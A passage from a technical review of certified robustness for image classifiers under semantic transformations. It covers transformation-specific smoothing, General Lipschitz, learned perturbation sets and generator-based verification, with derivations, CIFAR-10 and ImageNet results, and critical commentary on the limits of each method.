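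Durand and colleagues treat these results as signs that the networks are vulnerable to camera movement. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because their bounds also include images that no camera movement produces, and a network may fail only on those. They mention that splitting the range of angles into smaller intervals is the usual remedy for large movements, and the Super-DeepG results suggest this could raise the certified shares considerably. Searching real camera positions for misclassifications would show how many of the uncertified images actually fail.

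## Random sampling over transformation parameters instead of pixels

The verifiers described so far work best on small images and on changes that a linear layer can represent. Randomised smoothing has neither restriction, because it only counts how often a network outputs each label. *TSS*, or transformation-specific smoothing (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021), applies it to structured perturbations. It draws random settings for brightness, contrast or blur instead of random noise for each pixel, applies each setting to the whole image, and takes a majority vote over the network's outputs.

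### A certified range for brightness

Take a uniform brightness shift, x + β. The smoothed classifier g is built and certified as follows:

1. To classify x, g draws many random shifts b from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. Each b applies equally to every pixel. The base network f labels each x + b, and g returns the most frequent label.
2. If the delivered image is already too bright by β, g votes over x + β + b. The total shift β + b has the same bell curve as before, centred on β instead of zero.
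3. For a fixed image x, the label depends on a single number, the total shift. If the winning class had a vote share of at least pA around zero, its share around β is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |β|/τ), by the same worst-case argument as in pixel space.
4. This share stays above one half as long as |β| < τΦ⁻¹(pA).

The certified range does not depend on the number of pixels. With τ = 0.4 and pA = 0.95, it is 0.66, or 168/255. Independent pixel noise with the same standard deviation and vote share gives an L2 radius of 0.66, which on ImageNet covers a uniform shift of only 0.43/255. Both kinds of noise typically move an ImageNet picture by an L2 distance of about 155. But brightness noise shifts every pixel value by the same amount and leaves the scene recognisable, while pixel noise changes each of the 150,528 values independently and hides most of the detail. However, the brightness certificate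 covers only brightness shifts, so it gives no protection if even one pixel changes independently.

### Transformations that combine into one

Step 2 works because a shift of β followed by a shift of b equals a single shift of β + b. The classifier receives an image that has already changed and adds its own random change, so the proof needs the two changes to combine into one of the same kind. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it with parameter α and then with β always equals applying it once with some third parameter.

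Gaussian blur passes the test because two Gaussian blurs in a row make one wider Gaussian blur, whose squared width is the sum of the two squared widths. Uniform haze of a fixed colour also passes, because two layers make one denser layer. The box blur of the previous section fails because two box blurs produce a kernel that peaks in the middle. A polynomial bias field that multiplies the image also fails, because the product of two fields of order three generally has order six.

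Blur can only increase, so one-sided noise suits it better than a bell curve. Li and colleagues draw the squared width from an exponential distribution with mean m. If the delivered image already has a blur of squared width α, the whole distribution moves up by α, and its density there is e^(α/m) times what it was. The settings that led to wrong labels held at most 1 − pA of the votes before, so they hold at most e^(α/m)(1 − pA) afterwards. The answer is therefore certain to stay the same while

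α < −m ln(2(1 − pA)).

With m = 10 and pA = 0.99, the limit is 39, which corresponds to a blur with a standard deviation of just over six pixels.

Brightness and contrast together are resolvable, but the parameters do not simply add. Li and colleagues write the change as e^k(x + b), where k sets the contrast. Two changes in a row give

e^(k₁+k₂)(x + b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂),

so the first contrast change rescales the brightness noise b₂. They first bound how far this rescaling can lower the vote share and then apply the Gaussian formula. Suppose both kinds of noise have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the vote share is 0.99. The formula then certifies a brightness shift of 0.4 combined with a contrast increase by a factor of 1.4, but not the same shift combined with a contrast reduction to 0.6. Low contrast is again the harder case, as it was for smoothing with pixel noise.

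The model leaves out clipping, which matters for shifts of this size. A pixel of value 0.8 that brightens by 0.4 should reach 1.2, but an image file stores it as 1. If the random shift is then −0.4, the pixel ends at 0.6 instead of returning to 0.8, so the two shifts no longer combine into one. A certificate for shifts up to 0.4 is therefore strictly valid only for images that keep values above 1 and below 0, and cameras do not produce such images. Li and colleagues suggest treating the clipping limits as extra parameters but leave this to interested readers.

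### Rotation needs a chain of balls

Rotation is not exactly resolvable on a pixel grid, even though two 15° rotations add up to 30° geometrically. Each rotation requires estimating values between pixels, and two rounds of estimation blur the image slightly more than one. If a camera delivers an image at 15° and the classifier rotates it by another 15°, the result is therefore not quite the image rotated once by 30°.

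TSS returns to pixel noise for such cases. It rotates the image to many closely spaced angles and uses ordinary Gaussian smoothing to certify an L2 ball around each rotated copy. If the balls together contain the images at all the angles in between, and every ball is certified for the correct label, then the whole range of rotations is certified. Several hundred balls can cover a 30° rotation, which is far too large for a single ball to contain.

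The remaining task is to prove that no angle falls in a gap. Let M be the largest distance from any rotated image to the nearest sampled one. TSS bounds M in two stages:

1. Divide each interval between neighbouring sampled angles with a finer set of angles, and measure the squared distance from each finer rotation to the two sampled images at the ends.
2. Add an allowance for what could happen between the finer angles. It comes from a Lipschitz constant for the squared distance, which Li and colleagues derive from the colour differences between neighbouring pixels.

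The proof succeeds if the bound on M is smaller than the certified radius at every sampled angle. Each sampled angle needs up to 10,000 runs of the network, while the finer angles need only image arithmetic. For CIFAR-10, this arithmetic took less than two seconds with 556 sampled angles and 200 finer ones per interval. The voting takes much longer, although the program stops as soon as one angle fails. Certifying an ImageNet picture took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds.

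### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each transformation and tested it on 500 images, with an error probability of 0.1% per certificate. The first two columns of figures show clean and certified accuracy, in percent. The last column shows the accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet network, which scores 74.4% on clean images, when an attacker searched the same range for a setting that fooled it.

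| Transformation and range | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ordinary ImageNet network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±0.4 | 87.8 / 87.0 | 72.2 / 70.0 | 18.4 |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 86.8 / 82.4 | 72.2 / 61.4 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian blur, up to 4 pixels (CIFAR-10) or 6 pixels (ImageNet) | 76.2 / 63.6 | 59.2 / 51.6 | 8.2 |
| Rotation, ±30° | 82.6 / 63.6 | 46.2 / 30.4 | 37.0 |
| Scaling, ±30% | 79.8 / 58.8 | 50.8 / 26.4 | 49.8 |

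The brightness certificates cover shifts of up to 102/255 (0.4 of the pixel range) on 70% of ImageNet images, whereas the average pixel-space certificate covers only 0.4/255. The method reduced clean accuracy by about two points. Widening the brightness range from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered the certified share only slightly, from 70.0% to 69.6%. Widening the contrast range had a larger effect. With the brightness range held at 0.4, increasing the contrast range from 40% to 50% lowered the share from 61.4% to 45.0%.

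The guarantees for rotation and scaling are much weaker because they depend on pixel noise. For rotation, clean accuracy on ImageNet falls by 28 points. Only 9.8% of images pass at σ = 0.25, where the balls are small, and 20.0% pass at σ = 1.0, where the network loses too much accuracy. The best of the three levels, σ = 0.5, gives the 30.4% in the table, with a margin of error of about four points for 500 images.

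Under rotation attacks, the certified network classified 37.8% of images correctly, barely more than the ordinary network's 37.0%. Under scaling attacks, the certified network was clearly worse, at 36.4% against 49.8%. For these two transformations, certification provides a proof but lowers accuracy on clean images and brings little or no gain in measured robustness. For brightness, contrast and blur, it provides a proof and also improves measured robustness.

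### Tests on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Li and colleagues also took the networks they had trained for a combination of blur, brightness, contrast and translation (a sideways or vertical shift) and tested them on the corruption benchmarks. These tests measured only accuracy. Fog is not among the four transformations, so no certificate connects a foggy picture in ImageNet-C with its clean original. The guarantee covers 58.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 32.8% of ImageNet images, and applies only to the four transformations combined, within fairly narrow limits such as ±10% brightness on CIFAR-10 and ±20% on ImageNet.

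The accuracies below, in percent, are for the highest severity, with 500 images for each of 19 corruptions.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, TSS | CIFAR-10, AugMix | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, TSS | ImageNet, AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 82.4 | 71.8 | 82.4 | 56.8 | 35.8 | 56.6 |
| Contrast | 23.8 | 49.8 | 26.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| Fog | 63.4 | 62.0 | 65.4 | 24.0 | 18.0 | 22.2 |
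| Frost | 59.2 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 21.6 | 22.6 | 24.8 |
| Motion blur | 54.8 | 70.2 | 68.6 | 14.2 | 11.4 | 25.2 |
| Pixelation | 42.0 | 76.0 | 59.0 | 19.6 | 55.6 | 39.2 |
| All 19 | 53.9 | 67.4 | 65.5 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 25.7 |

On CIFAR-10, TSS beats AugMix by two points on average, but TSS was trained on four of the 19 corruptions: brightness, contrast, Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise. On the other 15, TSS averages 68.1% and AugMix 67.4%, practically a tie, though TSS still beats the ordinary network by more than 11 points. On ImageNet, AugMix is ahead.

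The brightness row is surprising, since the TSS network was trained on brightness changes. Its lower clean accuracy explains much of the loss better than Li and colleagues' suggestion that the images are so heavily altered that even people struggle with them. The ordinary ImageNet network still classified 56.8% of those images correctly. The TSS network is about 13 points behind it on clean ImageNet images and 21 points behind on brightened ones. On CIFAR-10, it is 11 points behind on both.

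### General Lipschitz and later work

TSS needs a new derivation for each combination of transformations. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) replaces the derivations with a numerical procedure. It estimates how fast the vote share could fall, for the worst possible base classifier, as the parameters move away from "no change", and adds up these drops along a path. If the share is still above one half at the end of the path, every setting along it is safe. The procedure runs once for each network and transformation, and then each new image needs only a vote over 1,000 copies.

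The method handles gamma changes, which are awkward for a linear transformation layer. They are resolvable because two gamma changes in a row equal a single one with the exponents multiplied. On ImageNet, the method certified 66% of 500 test images for exponents between 0.5 and 1, and also 66% for exponents between 1 and 2. It certified 69% for brightness shifts up to 0.4, compared with 68% for TSS, and 62% for brightness and contrast together, compared with 59% for TSS.

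The largest reported gain is for brightness combined with translation, where General Lipschitz certified 46% and TSS only 2%. This gap probably comes more from how the two methods were run than from the theory. Brightness and translation parameters are both additive, and for additive transformations with Gaussian noise, the General Lipschitz formula reduces to the one in TSS. Contrast combined with translation remains difficult to certify. The certified share was 9%, because the random changes were so strong that the correct class often received less than half of the votes.

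General Lipschitz requires resolvable transformations, so it does not cover rotation, as Korzh and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 preprint. Its stated error probability of 0.1% appears to cover only the vote count, not the numerical estimate of how fast the votes can change. That makes its certificates somewhat less rigorous than those of TSS.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) attempts to provide formal guarantees with this kind of smoothing. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) smooths a radar image classifier over synthetic views and reports better accuracy under attack than smoothing with pixel noise. Those gains are in measured accuracy, like the TSS results on ImageNet-C.

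### Learning a corruption from examples

Nobody has a short formula for frost on a lens or for the way light from a new direction falls across a room. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, proposed learning such changes from pairs of pictures, one clean and one corrupted. They used a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks that train together:

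- The encoder receives both pictures and produces a code z, a list of numbers that describes the corruption.
- The decoder g receives the clean picture and the code and tries to reproduce the corrupted picture.
- The prior network receives only the clean picture and predicts which codes are likely. Training penalises differences between its prediction and the encoder's output.

After training, the decoder can corrupt a new picture x without needing a corrupted version of it. The learned perturbation set contains every image g(z, x) whose code z lies within a distance ε of the centre that the prior network predicts, measured in that network's standard deviations. The norm ball is therefore defined over codes instead of pixels. Wong and Kolter choose ε so that the ball contains the codes of all pairs in a validation set.

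Certification then works as it does in pixel space. The procedure adds Gaussian noise to the code, generates a corrupted image from each noisy code, takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions, and computes a radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) in the space of codes.

### Certificates for learned corruptions and lighting

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter took the training pairs from 12 of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions at the highest severity, leaving out the three noise types. Because training included the corruptions, the accuracies are not comparable with those of networks trained without them. The full learned set has a radius of 28. Balls of radius 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 contain the codes of a quarter, half and three quarters of the corrupted images.

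| Noise on the code | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the 12 corruptions | Certified at 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 | Certified at 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.84 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 34.7 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.22 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 66.1 | 15.3 | 0 |
| σ = 3.19 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 86.7 | 39.4 | 0 |

The certified accuracy reported for σ = 3.19 at radius 2.7 looks doubtful because it equals the clean accuracy. This would require every correctly classified image to be certified at that radius, yet fewer than half of them are certified at 3.9. The more reliable result is that the method certifies up to 39.4% of images at a radius that contains half of the corruptions.

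That half consists of the milder corruptions. Wong and Kolter found that each type of corruption has its own range of distances. Defocus blur and JPEG compression lie mostly within 3.9, while fog, frost, snow, frosted-glass blur and elastic distortion lie beyond 5. Fog, on which pixel-space smoothing did badly, is therefore beyond every radius at which the table shows certificates.

The noise probably caused the failure at 10.2. Wong and Kolter note that the random codes needed for certification are long, with a typical length of about 23. That appears to be the length for σ = 1 in a space of about 500 dimensions. At σ = 3.19, the typical length would be about 71, far outside the learned set's radius of 28, so the decoder would have to generate images from codes unlike those it had trained on.

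The lighting experiment used real photographs instead of simulated corruptions. The Multi-Illumination dataset has about 1,000 indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label each pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. No photograph of a scene counts as the clean one, so the autoencoder was trained on random pairs of photographs of the same scene.

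The smoothed network labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under varied lighting. At a radius of 7.35, which contains half of the lighting changes, 12.4% of pixels were both correct and certified. An ordinary network trained directly on the photographs under all lightings reached 45.2% accuracy, but without certificates. Smoothing can therefore certify predictions under real lighting changes, but a map with only one pixel in eight correct and certified is of little practical use.

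### How well the learned set covers real corruptions

A certificate over a learned set applies to the pictures that the decoder generates, so it protects against real frost only if the decoder can produce that frost. Wong and Kolter address this with measurements and a theorem, which shows that if training brings the autoencoder's loss low enough, the set contains a close match for the corrupted picture. The match becomes exact only at a theoretical limit that, as they note, real autoencoders may never reach.

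For each pair taken from the test set, they searched the ball of codes for the generated picture closest to the real corrupted one. The table lists the mean squared difference per pixel value for this best match and, for comparison, for a random picture from the set.

| Learned set | Best match | Random picture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, 12 corruptions | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Multi-Illumination photographs | 0.006 | 0.049 |
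| MNIST, rotation, translation and skew | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| MNIST, L-infinity noise of up to 0.3 | 0.25–0.27 | 0.32 |

The first three sets clearly capture something about the corruptions, since the best match is five to eight times closer than a random picture. For L-infinity noise, the best match is hardly closer than a random picture, even with a model whose code had 784 numbers, as many as an MNIST picture has pixels. On this evidence, the method suits structured perturbations better than independent pixel noise.

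An error of 0.005 is large by the standards of certification. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it means a typical difference of 0.07, or 18/255, per value and an L2 distance of about 3.9 for a CIFAR-10 picture. A pixel-space certificate around each generated picture could in principle cover the mismatch, as the chain of balls does for rotation, but the average certified radius of pixel-smoothed networks on CIFAR-10 is only about 0.46. The error figures are also averages over test images with the same 12 corruption types as the training data, so they do not limit the error for the worst picture or for a new kind of corruption.

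The set can also be too large. The trained decoder can still produce some pictures that no real corruption would, and Wong and Kolter prefer a set that is too large to one that misses real cases. At the full radius for lighting, the worst generated pictures have dark shadows that begin to obscure the objects. Requiring the same answer on those pictures raises the same problem as a large pixel ball.

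Smoothing over codes has another gap. The proof compares votes around two different codes, both applied to the clean picture, but a deployed classifier receives only the corrupted picture and would have to run the decoder on that. Its vote is sure to match the one in the proof only if corrupting a picture twice is equivalent to corrupting it once with another code, and training doesn't ensure this. Strictly, the certificate therefore applies to a vote that requires the clean picture.

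### Verifying a classifier together with a generator

A deterministic verifier avoids this last problem because it involves no vote. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) places the trained decoder in front of the classifier, much like a transformation layer, and uses a verifier to prove that the classifier labels g(z, x) correctly for every code z in the ball. The proof applies directly to the corrupted picture the classifier receives, as long as the decoder can generate it. But the decoder is also a neural network, so the verifier has to bound two networks in sequence, including curved activation functions such as the sigmoid.

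This limits the size of the problems. The Marabou team submitted a benchmark of this type to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). It joins a decoder to an MNIST classifier, and its only corruption is shear, which slants the digit and already has a simple formula.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which presents the same framework, acknowledges that the classifiers it can verify are smaller than popular designs such as ResNet. It also acknowledges that the value of a proof depends on how well the generator captures real changes, and that the conditions under which theory guarantees a good fit may not hold in practice. As a remedy, it proposes that people inspect the generated images and the counterexamples, much as industry verification teams keep revising their specifications with the engineers who build the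 product.
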